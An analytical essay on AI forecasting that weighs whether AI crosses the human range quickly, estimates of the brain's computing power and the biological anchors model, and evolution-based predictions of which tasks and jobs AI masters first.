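In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky suggests that people picture intelligence as a line running from the village idiot to Einstein because they only ever deal with other humans. He prefers a longer line that begins with a mouse and a chimpanzee, places the idiot and Einstein almost on top of each other, and then continues far to the right. He puts them so close together because they have all the same brain parts, and any genetic differences between them are minor adjustments. When the cognitive scientist Douglas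 Hofstadter saw this drawing at a conference in 2006, he said Einstein ought to be way off on the right.

If Yudkowsky is right about the distances, AI might take decades to reach the level of an ordinary person and almost no time to go from there to genius. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander illustrates this with hypothetical dates in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). An AI that reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030 might match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January.

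The argument is weak where it infers from the similarity of human brains that little engineering is needed to get from one level of ability to another. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, from a research group that collects evidence about the future of AI, points out that a brain-dead person can have much the same brain architecture as a healthy one. That similarity doesn't make it easy to get from one to the other. Runners also have nearly identical bodies, yet the fastest cover a mile in about a quarter of the time a mediocre runner takes.

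AI Impacts also explains why people would differ in intelligence even if brains were very hard to improve. Every generation acquires new harmful mutations, and natural selection takes time to remove them. Similarly, removing a random part from an engine usually makes it worse, but this doesn't mean the engine was easy to design or adding a random part would improve it. The variation among people is therefore weak evidence of how fast AI will progress, although Erdil uses it as a clue to which tasks AI will master first.

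### How long machines took to cross the human range

AI Impacts has also tested the claim against history by recording when machines entered and left the human range at a task. It published the results in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) and its companion pages. Katja Grace, who leads the group, compiled the figures for Go in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) and had already given a rough figure for backgammon in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015).

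| Task | Start | Finish | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | About 49 |
| Checkers | Respectable amateur, 1952 | Win over the second-highest-rated player ever, 1994 | About 40 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Best player, 2017 | Over 30 |
| Backgammon | Low human level | Superhuman | About 20 |
| StarCraft (a video game) | Beginner | High professional | About 20 |
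| Naming pictures (ImageNet) | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

Except on ImageNet, AI took a long time to cross the human range on these tasks, which is evidence against a general rule that it crosses quickly. But most of the tasks are games, as AI Impacts acknowledges, and all of the systems were narrow. Grace saw no obvious reason why a general system would cross faster than narrow ones, though she thought it might if added hardware improved its abilities faster than it improved those of chess programs.

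A crossing time depends on two quantities:

years to cross = width of the human range ÷ progress per year

Yudkowsky's argument concerns only the width of the human range, which he measures by differences in brain design. Even if he is right, a forecaster needs to know how quickly machines improve, and on what scale to measure that improvement.

### What the choice of endpoints does

The starting date for the chess figure comes from a graph by Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it. He rated a 1957 program at 800, about the level of a beginner. The end date depends on the milestone chosen. Using Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 would make the crossing 40 years, but winning one match does not prove that a program is the stronger player overall. AI Impacts therefore used 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2902 and passed the highest human rating.

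Early Go programs seldom entered tournaments, so the starting date for Go is based on informed guesses. Progress was also uneven, which the average doesn't show. Alexander recounts that in 1997 the best program beat an 11-year-old only with a large head start. By September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in an even game. Six months later, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Go programs therefore crossed the human range in months, if the range starts at the weakest professional instead of a beginner.

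The human range is much narrower on ImageNet, a test that allows five guesses at what each picture shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) sets the bottom of the range at 81%, the median score of five untrained people, and the top at 94.9%, the score of one person who had practised on a few hundred pictures. Nobody makes a career of this task, so the range includes no equivalent of a world champion. It also includes no real beginners, because the untrained people had been identifying things by sight all their lives.

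The choice of scale matters as well. Chess uses Elo ratings, in which a player rated d points above an opponent should score 10^(d/400) times as much as that opponent when they play each other. We can put ImageNet on a similar scale by treating each picture as an opponent and comparing the odds of naming it correctly. The distance from 81% to 94.9% is then about 256 points, while chess has about 2,100 points between a beginner and Rybka. Programs gained some 43 points a year in chess and 78 a year on ImageNet, where they went from 84.7% to 95.5%. On this rough conversion, progress on ImageNet was less than twice as fast as in chess, so most of the difference between 3 years and 49 comes from the width of the range.

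The chess figure also reflects how chess programs worked. According to Grace, each doubling of computing power added only 30 to 60 points, because the number of possible positions multiplies with every move a program looks ahead. At 60 points per doubling, crossing the range through hardware alone would take 35 doublings, or one every 17 months for 49 years. Grace uses the weak link between brain size and intelligence in people to estimate, very roughly, that doubling the size of a human brain would add around 300 points. If future AI gained that much from each doubling of computing power, seven doublings would be enough. She warns that every step of this estimate is doubtful.

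Another problem with using any of these figures against Yudkowsky is that, as a commenter on Grace's essay pointed out, a beginner and a champion differ in training as well as in general intelligence. A girl who learns chess at six and becomes a grandmaster at sixteen crosses most of the range with the same brain. The 49 years therefore measure how long programs took to make up for both talent and practice, while Yudkowsky's claim is about talent. A fairer test, which none of these histories provides, would give everyone, human or machine, the same small amount of practice at a new task and compare how well they did.

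### Mathematics from 2024 to 2026

Progress in mathematics has been much closer to what Yudkowsky expected. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that GPT-4o, released that May, solved 12% of the problems on the AIME, an exam for strong American high-school students. In July 2024, a pair of specialised Google DeepMind systems reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, though they took up to three days over some problems. A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard within the contestants' time limit. In November 2026, about two and a half years after GPT-4o's release, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof.

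As with chess, the length of the crossing depends on the starting point. It took about six years if it began with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could add two-digit numbers but usually failed with four-digit ones, and ended with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It took 70 years if it began in 1956, when a program called Logic Theorist was proving theorems from a logic textbook. The end point is also hard to define, because mathematics has no equivalent of Elo ratings. Proving one great theorem with a mathematician's help does not establish that AI is better than the best mathematicians at everything they do.

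Still, no reasonable choice of endpoints makes the last part of the crossing slow. Chess programs took decades to get from good amateur to champion, while AI covered a comparable distance in mathematics in a few years. The old crossing times are therefore a poor guide to how long a modern system will spend in the human range. Progress in mathematics was probably helped by the fact that a computer can check a formal proof without waiting for an experiment. Sotala had suggested combining such checking with a learned sense of which steps are worth trying, and DeepMind's 2024 system worked in roughly this way. Progress may be slower in subjects where a result takes months to check.

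### Alexander's explanations for the slow crossings

Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw Grace's data, then looked for a way to reconcile the two. He first considered the harmful mutations that AI Impacts describes. They explain why people differ, but not why those differences should look large compared with the gap between a person and a mouse.

Alexander then considered the possibility that brains are powerful machines built for other purposes. He imagines a child whose parents have locked her expensive gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages only a couple of operations a second. People may play chess in a similarly indirect way, with champions able to use more of their brain's power. The human range in chess would then be wide because weak players use so little of what they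 have. Alexander's own objection was driving, which relies on sight and movement, the things brains are built for, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best. The operator Waymo now reports far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have in the same cities, but reaching that level took years.

Another of Alexander's explanations is that a machine's overall score averages very different abilities. A self-driving car may have faster reactions than any person but a worse grasp of what to do on ice, so its average stays within the human range for a long time. He found it surprising that such averages should fall there so often. A reader plausibly suggested that people only bother to compare humans with computers when both have a chance, which is why nobody holds contests between accountants and spreadsheets. The averaging explanation fits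 the uneven abilities of today's models well, and it implies that a machine's overall score can stay in the human range for a long time while its separate skills improve rapidly.

Finally, Alexander suggests that Yudkowsky's drawing is wrong and the human range is enormous. On an imaginary scale where a mouse scores 10 and a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot might score 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. Most of the distance from mouse to Einstein would then lie within the human range. As weak evidence, he notes that the brains of 46 men in one sample differed in volume by up to 450 cubic centimetres, not much less than the gap between the smallest of them and a chimpanzee's.

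If the range is this wide, AI that improved at a steady rate would take a long time to cross it. But evolution produced the whole range quickly by its own standards, which suggests that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design exists. In that case, AI might not improve at a steady rate. Alexander compared this to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding hydrogen. He admitted that the chess and driving software of the time did not show this pattern.

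### Kelly's objection to a single scale

All of these explanations assume that mice, people and machines can be placed on one line, which Kelly denies. Nobody can put a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla in order of intelligence, because each is good at different things. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly thinks of a mind as a bundle of abilities, each with its own scale, and concludes that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. AI Impacts concedes part of this when it says there is no good general measure of performance across different minds.

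The objection is serious for Yudkowsky's drawing. The distance between Einstein and the village idiot is small if we compare their brain anatomy and large if we compare their physics papers, and no fact about intelligence in general settles which comparison to use. If the objection is right, there is also no single moment at which AI reaches the human level.

However, it does not rule out AI that surpasses people. If one system does better than another at every task, it is more capable overall, even if no one can combine the tasks into one number. An adult is better than a toddler at nearly everything, and we don't need a universal measure of intelligence to say so. Kelly replies that engineering always involves trade-offs, so no all-purpose mind could outdo specialised ones. This is true for a fixed amount of computation, but the amounts here are far from equal. A general system with a million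 times more computation than a specialised one may still beat it.

Kelly also asks why humans could not already be at the maximum. They are not at the maximum in chess and Go, where programs have kept improving for years after they passed the best players. The strongest chess program of 2020 had a rating of 3558, nearly 700 points above the highest any person has reached. There is no such record for abilities such as political judgement or running a company, and Sotala's point about the birth canal is only a reason to doubt that evolution stopped at the maximum.

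## The view that the brain shows how much computing power is enough

Even if the human level has no special place on the scale of intelligence, the brain proves that a certain amount of hardware can reach it. A person can learn physics with an organ that weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses 20 watts. If forecasters knew how much computing the brain does, they would know an amount that is enough for human-level intelligence, given the right software. This existence proof doesn't show that a machine needs as much computing as a brain, because a better design might need less.

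### From synapses to FLOP

Erdil's estimate of the brain's speed starts with its synapses, the connections through which neurons send each other signals. Erdil counts about 10^14 of them and assumes that each fires between 1 and 100 times a second on average. A firing synapse passes on a signal whose size depends on the strength of the connection, so it does roughly the job of a weight in an artificial network. Counting each firing as about one FLOP gives

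10^14 synapses × 1 to 100 firings per second = 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP per second

Over the billion seconds it takes to reach the age of 30, that comes to

10^14 to 10^16 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP

Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) gives a wider range, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. His colleague Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) cites his figures as 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each firing 0.1 to 2 times a second, or 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 firings a second in total. The range extends to 10^17 because a computer might need dozens of operations to reproduce what one firing does.

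Counting synapses is one of four methods Carlsmith considered, and the others give different estimates because they measure different things. One alternative is to find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, then scale up the computing power the computer needs to the size of the whole brain. Hans Moravec did this with the retina in 1988 and got 10^13 operations a second. The estimate depends on how efficient the program is and whether it does everything that part of the brain does. Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight because the retina differs from the rest of the brain, and because nobody is sure of everything the visual cortex does.

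Physics also limits how much computing the brain can do. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every useful operation erases at least one bit, that is also the most operations the brain can perform each second. This limit is far above the other estimates because it reflects what a perfectly efficient machine could do with 20 watts. Carlsmith's remaining method uses the rate at which information travels around the brain, but he discussed it only briefly and did not check the estimates.

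He concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that a machine would need more than 10^21, a million times as much, at under 10%. He also warns that a computer with enough FLOP per second may lack something else, such as memory. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he couldn't store the 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths, so his program had to work out the brain's wiring again at every step.

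If 10^15 FLOP per second is right, hardware was already fast enough in 2020. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, could perform 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second. But training a network takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that uses 10^10 FLOP to label a picture and took 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. Forecasters who use the brain as a guide have therefore turned to estimating how much computation it takes to produce a mind, rather than to run one.

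### What fits in the genome

The estimate of 10^24 FLOP treats childhood as the brain's equivalent of training, but evolution had already been shaping brains for hundreds of millions of years. If evolution did most of the training and childhood only finishes it, the estimate is far too low.

Erdil rejects this possibility because the genome is too small to hold the results of such training. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs, each one of four chemical letters. Recording a letter takes two bits, so the whole genome holds about 750 megabytes (Erdil's own figure is 400). He estimates that the brain's connection strengths would take up 100 terabytes, over 130,000 times as much. The part of the genome that varies from person to person compresses to about 4 megabytes.

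DNA has room for the brain's general layout, its rules for learning and some instincts, but not for most connection strengths, which each person has to learn from scratch. This limit is called the genome bottleneck. Evolution therefore resembles a search for good learning algorithms, in which each animal's life tests one design. The AI equivalent of evolution is researchers trying out new architectures and training methods, and the equivalent of childhood is a single training run.

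The argument rules out a genome that lists every connection strength, but not one that gives the brain a head start. A short program can generate a lot of structure, and a foal can walk within hours of birth. Cotra suggests that babies may be born with some grasp of faces, language and how objects behave, which a machine would have to learn or its designers would have to supply. Genome size also doesn't show how intelligent an animal will be, since mice have about as many base pairs as people.

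### The biological anchors model

A forecaster can choose from at least two biological quantities, the computation in one lifetime and the computation in all of evolution, which differ by a factor of about 10^17. Cotra's biological anchors model divides its probability among these two and several quantities in between. It forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and then when a developer could afford it.

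The table lists her anchors and the weight she gives each. The typical requirements are medians from Epoch AI's summary of the model.

| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Typical requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain's speed, with practice attempts of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
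| Genome | Brain's speed, with one parameter per byte of DNA | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain's speed, with attempts of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain's speed, with attempts of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | Not estimated | 10% |

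The three horizon anchors carry 65% of the weight, and they take only one number from the brain, its speed. Cotra assumes that a transformative model would run at about 10^16 FLOP per second, ten times her central estimate for a brain, because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. She then uses the record of existing networks to estimate how many parameters such a model would have and how many attempts it would need to learn from. The total is

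training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per attempt × number of attempts

The length of an attempt, which Cotra calls the effective horizon, is the time it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. If the model needs 10^14 attempts, training takes 3 × 10^31 FLOP with 30-second attempts, 3 × 10^34 with eight-hour attempts, and 3 × 10^37 with year-long attempts. These totals are within a factor of about three of the medians in the table.

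Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, who was then running Open Philanthropy, uses the example of an essay to explain why it is so hard to settle. A model could be trained to write whole essays, which would take a long time per attempt, or to add one good sentence to an unfinished essay, a step it could then repeat until the essay was done. Training would take far less computing power if research and management also break down into short steps than if they depend on judgement that can be assessed only after a year.

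The evolution anchor rests on a simpler calculation. Cotra assumes that the typical ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10^4 FLOP per second, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Leaving out larger animals makes less difference than you might expect. By her figures, all 7 billion people alive in 2020 together performed about 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, slightly less than the worms did.

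She gave the lifetime anchor so little weight partly because AI systems learn from far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime. She estimated that GPT-3 learned from about 100 lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, from 10,000 lifetimes of play. She therefore multiplied the lifetime figure of 10^24 by about a thousand. Even at the higher figure, training would have cost between $30 million and $1 billion, which a company could have afforded, and she thought one would already have done it if it worked. This is reasonable evidence against a very low requirement in 2020, but it assumes that companies knew what to train.

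She also argued against the genome anchor because researchers had tried and failed to build models that pick up new video games quickly. If a model needed only as many parameters as a mouse has bytes of DNA, training one to do this would have cost about $2.25 million in 2020. At the other extreme, she estimated that training AlphaStar took less computation than one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar was much more capable than the jellyfish-like creatures that had the first neurons. She took this as a sign that engineers can improve on evolution by a huge factor.

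### From a requirement to a date

A requirement becomes a date through growth in effective compute, which is computation multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. Epoch AI lists the trends that Cotra projected. Algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and from 2025 the amount that developers spent on their largest training runs would double every two years. Together these come to about 1.3 doublings a year, or a tenfold increase every 2.6 years:

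years to wait = factors of ten still missing × 2.6

Because growth compounds, even a large disagreement about the requirement changes the forecast date fairly little. The short-horizon and long-horizon medians differ by a factor of 100,000, which growth at this rate would cover in 13 years. The gap is wider in the full model because Cotra expected all three trends to slow eventually. For instance, she capped spending at 1% of the largest country's economic output.

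Her model put the chance of affordable transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. According to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the 2052 date now looks much too late, mainly because algorithms improved faster than she had assumed.

### Erdil's four conditions

Where Cotra estimated how much training the methods of 2020 would need, Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, asks what would be sufficient with methods as good as the brain's. He argues that if a human brain can do a task, a neural network can do it too, given:

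1. a computer that performs 10^15 FLOP per second while the network runs
2. 10^24 FLOP of training
3. a training algorithm that is much smaller than 100 megabytes and takes much less than 10^45 FLOP to discover
4. as much training data as a person takes in over a lifetime

The size limit on the algorithm comes from the genome. The limit of 10^45 is the largest amount of useful computation that the laws of thermodynamics would have allowed during evolution. It is 10,000 times higher than Cotra's evolution anchor because she estimated how much computing nervous systems did, while Erdil wanted a number that evolution could not have exceeded.

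Erdil says that on most tasks, developers have met every condition except the third, since the largest training runs passed 10^24 FLOP in about 2023. To estimate when they will find a good enough algorithm, he treats AI research as a search and measures its progress by how much computation has been used for that research.

By early 2025, he estimates, developers had spent between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP in total. He assumes that the search is equally likely to succeed at each further factor of ten up to 10^45, and that total spending will grow a thousandfold, or three factors of ten, by the end of the decade. Starting from 10^30, there are fifteen factors of ten to go, so

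chance of success by 2030 = 3 ÷ (45 − 30) = 3 ÷ 15 = 20%

The result barely changes with the starting point. It changes somewhat more if Cotra's figure for evolution replaces the thermodynamic limit:

| Computation spent by early 2025 | Chance if the limit is 10^45 | Chance if the limit is 10^41 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 3 ÷ 19 = 16% | 3 ÷ 15 = 20% |
| 10^28 FLOP | 3 ÷ 17 = 18% | 3 ÷ 13 = 23% |
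| 10^30 FLOP | 3 ÷ 15 = 20% | 3 ÷ 11 = 27% |

Erdil halves the 20% in case the whole approach is wrong, which leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He argues that the true figure is significantly higher, though he can't say by how much. Developers can make up for a worse learning algorithm by spending more on training, whereas evolution couldn't give an animal a brain the size of a warehouse. Developers can also spread the cost of one training run over every copy of the model. He expects the first human-level systems to work this way.

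The calculation depends most on the assumption that every factor of ten is equally likely, so that the step from 10^44 to 10^45 has the same chance as the step from 10^30 to 10^31. Erdil chose this assumption because he saw no easy way to narrow the range. Someone who thinks that engineers search much more cleverly than natural selection would favour the low end. If half the probability lay between 10^30 and 10^35, the chance of success by 2030 would be 30%. Much of the computation that AI companies buy goes to training and running models with known methods, which does little to search for new ones. However, even if only a hundredth of it counted, the starting point would fall from 10^30 to 10^28, and the chance would drop by only two percentage points.

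### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejects the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He points out that a brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. We can see that the energy comparison is absurd because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He argues that they also use computation very differently, and that people take the computing comparison seriously only because they don't know how a brain computes or how the first human-level AI will.

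The comparison with watts is weaker than it looks, because giving networks more computation in training has improved them steadily for years, whereas extra electricity helps only if it is used for more computation. Forecasters therefore have good reason to track computation instead of watts, but that doesn't show that a FLOP produces as much ability in a chip as in a brain.

Yudkowsky thinks the rates differ because neurons are much slower than chips. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has time for only about 100 consecutive steps when it recognises a face. It relies on many neurons working in parallel, whereas a chip can do a billion steps a second in sequence. A fast processor can do the jobs of a thousand slow ones in turn, but the slow ones can't speed up a calculation in which each step needs the previous answer. A machine might therefore do some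 of the brain's work with far fewer operations. Today's language models make little use of this advantage because they produce each token in a few hundred very large parallel steps.

If a machine can manage with less computation than a brain, the brain's amount is still enough, so this part of the objection doesn't refute the existence proof. It is a problem only for forecasters who treat the brain's amount as the most likely requirement.

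His point about knowledge is harder to answer. The computing power needed to build a mind falls as the builders learn more. Forecasters can plot the growth of computing power, but they have no graph of what builders understand or of how quickly that understanding lowers the requirement. In one of the conversations, an imaginary Moravec replies that evolution has no foresight, so engineers with as much computing power as a brain shouldn't find it hard to work out the rest. Yudkowsky answers that by the same logic, supercomputers with far more computing power than a spider's brain should already match a spider's agility and vision.

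Erdil's later calculation can be read as an attempt to supply the missing graph by measuring the search for algorithms in FLOP. Yudkowsky had already objected to that kind of measurement when he discussed an earlier estimate of evolution's total computation. He says that researchers who think about a problem and test a few designs use computation so differently from natural selection that comparing the amounts is pointless.

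### Karnofsky's case for bounds

Karnofsky had already defended Cotra's model against objections of this kind in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He concedes that the model assumes developers will build AI through brute-force trial and error on long tasks, which he thinks unlikely. It also treats computing power as the only serious obstacle, although developers may struggle to find the right data or to set up tasks that an AI can practise millions of times. He also concedes that the model leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter, whereas a climate model tries to include every major influence on the temperature.

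Karnofsky uses it to judge which probabilities are reasonable. Cotra projects that by 2060 developers could afford to train a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take an enormous amount of computation to attempt even once. They would also have had 40 years to improve their algorithms and collect data. Karnofsky would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then, and he puts the chance at 50%. He could sympathise with estimates between 25% and 75%, but not with any outside that range. His own estimate is at least 10% by 2036 and two in three by 2100.

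This answers the objection that brains and machines use computation differently, unless machines turn out to be vastly worse at using it. A builder who knows that a bridge has held a 40-tonne lorry can send a 10-tonne van across without knowing how the bridge spreads the load. But the computing power in Karnofsky's argument is enough only if the training method works at that scale. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, and suspected that GPT-3's design, enlarged to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far above GPT-3's level. The models of 2026 are far beyond that level, which counts against his guess, although developers have also added a lot of reinforcement learning since GPT-3.

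Even the evolution anchor is a less safe upper bound than it seems, because its 10^41 FLOP covers the activity of animals' nervous systems but not their environment. A developer who wanted to repeat evolution would also have to simulate the weather, food and predators. Cotra's 90% confidence that one of her anchors would be enough assumes that developers have suitable data and environments. She also acknowledges that simulating the DNA of very simple animals might take more computation than simulating their nerves. Still, developers don't have to copy evolution, and AlphaStar's success suggests that they can do far better.

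### Bodies and aircraft

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to counting the brain's operations at all. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she lists the belief that intelligence is all in the brain among four common fallacies about AI, and she uses Carlsmith's 10^15 estimate as an example. She thinks human thought depends on the body, including its senses, movements and emotions, so a computer that matched the brain's speed would still lack much of what makes people intelligent.

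Mitchell's objection bears more on Erdil's condition about data than on his conditions about computation. A child's training data includes the weight of a cup and the feeling of falling over. Developers have far more text than anyone could read, but no comparable record of touch and movement. If she is right, AI should do worst where people rely on bodily experience. The best models still have difficulty judging whether a car will fit a gap, which is consistent with this. But Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis without a body, so at least some of the most demanding human thought doesn't require one.

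Both sides of the argument about brain-based forecasts appeal to the history of flight. In *Biological Anchors*, an essay about the dispute between Cotra and Yudkowsky, Alexander explains the sceptics' argument that planes don't flap their wings like birds and cars don't have leg muscles, so there is little reason to expect AI to need the same resources as a brain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, drew the opposite lesson in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). Like brains, birds were complicated, efficient and poorly understood, but inventors didn't have to copy them. Powered flight came soon after engines produced enough power for their weight.

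These two lessons are compatible. Birds were a poor guide to how an aircraft would work, but they showed that something heavier than air could fly, and their muscles roughly indicated how much power flight would take. The analogy supports brain-based forecasts only if a lack of computing power has held back AI as weak engines held back flight. Epoch AI gives some evidence that it has, since researchers proposed many of today's successful methods decades before they had enough computing power to make them work well. But the Wright brothers needed a way to steer as well as a strong engine in 1903. They had spent years working out how to steer, and a forecaster couldn't have predicted how long that would take by measuring a bird's muscles.

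## The view that evolution explains which tasks AI masters first

Some forecasters predict the order in which AI will master tasks by looking at how long natural selection has acted on each human skill. They expect AI to be slow to match skills that are hundreds of millions of years old, such as seeing and walking, and quick to match recent ones, such as algebra. Counting the brain's operations doesn't show this order, though it might suggest when AI will have enough computing power to match people.

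The idea comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily reach an adult's level at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. Moravec's paradox was originally this comparison between reasoning and dealing with the physical world. Other people later stretched it into a general rule that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa.

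### Moravec's explanation

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) describes the experience behind the comparison. By 1965, programs could prove theorems in geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs did about as well as first-year college students, but the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Around 1990, Carnegie Mellon University had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, while roboticists could build only a complicated, unreliable machine for moving the pieces.

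Moravec concluded that reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting "in an absolute sense". Our ancestors had to see and move well to survive, so natural selection organised large parts of the brain efficiently for those jobs. Nobody admires these abilities because everyone has them. People reason with parts of the brain that are poorly organised for it, and they seemed good at reasoning only because they had no competition. Goldfeder and colleagues make the same argument and add that some animals easily do things people can't, such as navigating by echo.

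Moravec also estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times worse at perception, movement and common sense. A medical program of the time had so little common sense that it might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. In arithmetic, William Shanks spent years calculating pi by hand and published 707 digits in 1873, but every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989, a computer produced more than a billion digits within a few months.

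He expected robots to repeat the evolution of animals. They would have the brainpower of a reptile by 2010, learn like mammals by 2020, picture the world as monkeys do by 2030, and reason like people by 2040. The first of these generations would already clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals. He based the dates on his projections of computing power, because the evolutionary argument gives only the order in which the abilities appear.

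### Erdil's refinement

Erdil thinks Moravec was right about the importance of selection but wrong to rely on age alone. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. In his version, a human skill resists automation if it meets two conditions:

1. It is old enough for natural selection to have improved the design many times.
2. Being better at it made a large difference to survival and reproduction.

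The first condition matters because selection is slow. Even a trait as valuable as antibiotic resistance can take hundreds of generations to spread to most of the bacteria in a laboratory population. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Abstract reasoning is too recent to meet the first. Basic communication is old but fails the second, because an animal gains little from communicating well while the rest of its species communicates badly. That changed only when human culture began to develop quickly.

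Erdil concedes that the argument assumes evolution still had better designs to find. If it had reached the best possible visual system early on, hundreds of millions of further years would have added nothing. He takes AI's weakness at some tasks as evidence, though not decisive evidence, that the extra time helped. This reasoning is a little circular, since that weakness is what the theory is supposed to explain.

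Erdil adds that an AI can make up for worse algorithms by training on far more data than a person meets in a lifetime. Language evolved recently and text is abundant, so he finds it unsurprising that fluent chatbots arrived before autonomous robots. Those chatbots already existed when he wrote this in December 2024, so the example illustrates the theory but doesn't test it.

Computer vision fits this view less well. Recognising objects is an ancient skill that animals need to survive, but AI matched people at naming pictures years before it could hold a conversation. Erdil could reply that labelling a photograph is only a small part of seeing, and that researchers had collected over a million labelled photographs for the purpose. In that case, the data condition explains most of AI's early success at naming pictures.

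### Why differences between people might matter

Nobody can directly measure how much selection a skill has undergone, so Erdil uses how much people vary in that skill as a clue. Genes don't make anyone's metabolism ten times as efficient as someone else's, but he thinks they could easily make one mathematician ten times as productive as another. Wide variation therefore suggests that selection on a skill was weak, which in turn suggests that engineers can beat the brain's design for it.

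The clue works only if the people compared have had equal training. Most of the gap between a concert violinist and someone who has never touched a violin comes from practice.

Stuart Buck, commenting on a repost of Erdil's essay, objected that physical skill varies hugely too. Hardly anyone could become an Olympic gymnast or a professional basketball player, however hard they trained. Another reader answered that walking and running are ancient skills, but gymnastics isn't. The fastest marathon runner takes about two hours, and an ordinary 30-year-old could walk the distance in nine, or 4.5 times as long. But an ordinary person given 4.5 times as much thinking time as a chess champion would still lose to the champion.

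That answer depends on the choice of handicap. Extra time evens up a marathon because marathons are scored by time. It does little for a weak chess player, but removing enough of the champion's pieces would even up the game. Without a common scale for running and chess, a forecaster can make either spread look wider by choosing the handicap. Erdil's signal is therefore safer for comparing similar tasks, such as two kinds of office work, than for comparing office work with sport.

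### Which jobs go first

Erdil used these ideas to predict which work AI would partly or fully automate before the rest of the economy.

| Work | Prediction | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research | Early | Recent skill, large gaps between researchers; developers can buy or generate the missing data |
| Software engineering | Early | Recent skill, a great deal of published code |
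| Novels, music and digital art | Early | No older than language, plenty of examples, large gaps between artists |
| High-level management that can be done remotely | Partly early | Very recent skill, huge gaps between managers; data is scarce |
| Car repair, plumbing and surgery | Late | Heavy demands on perception and dexterity |

On this view, working in person does not protect a job from automation. Teachers and pharmacists usually work face to face, but Erdil thinks their jobs need no complex perception or movement. He expects people to keep the title of manager for social and legal reasons, while AI makes them much more productive.

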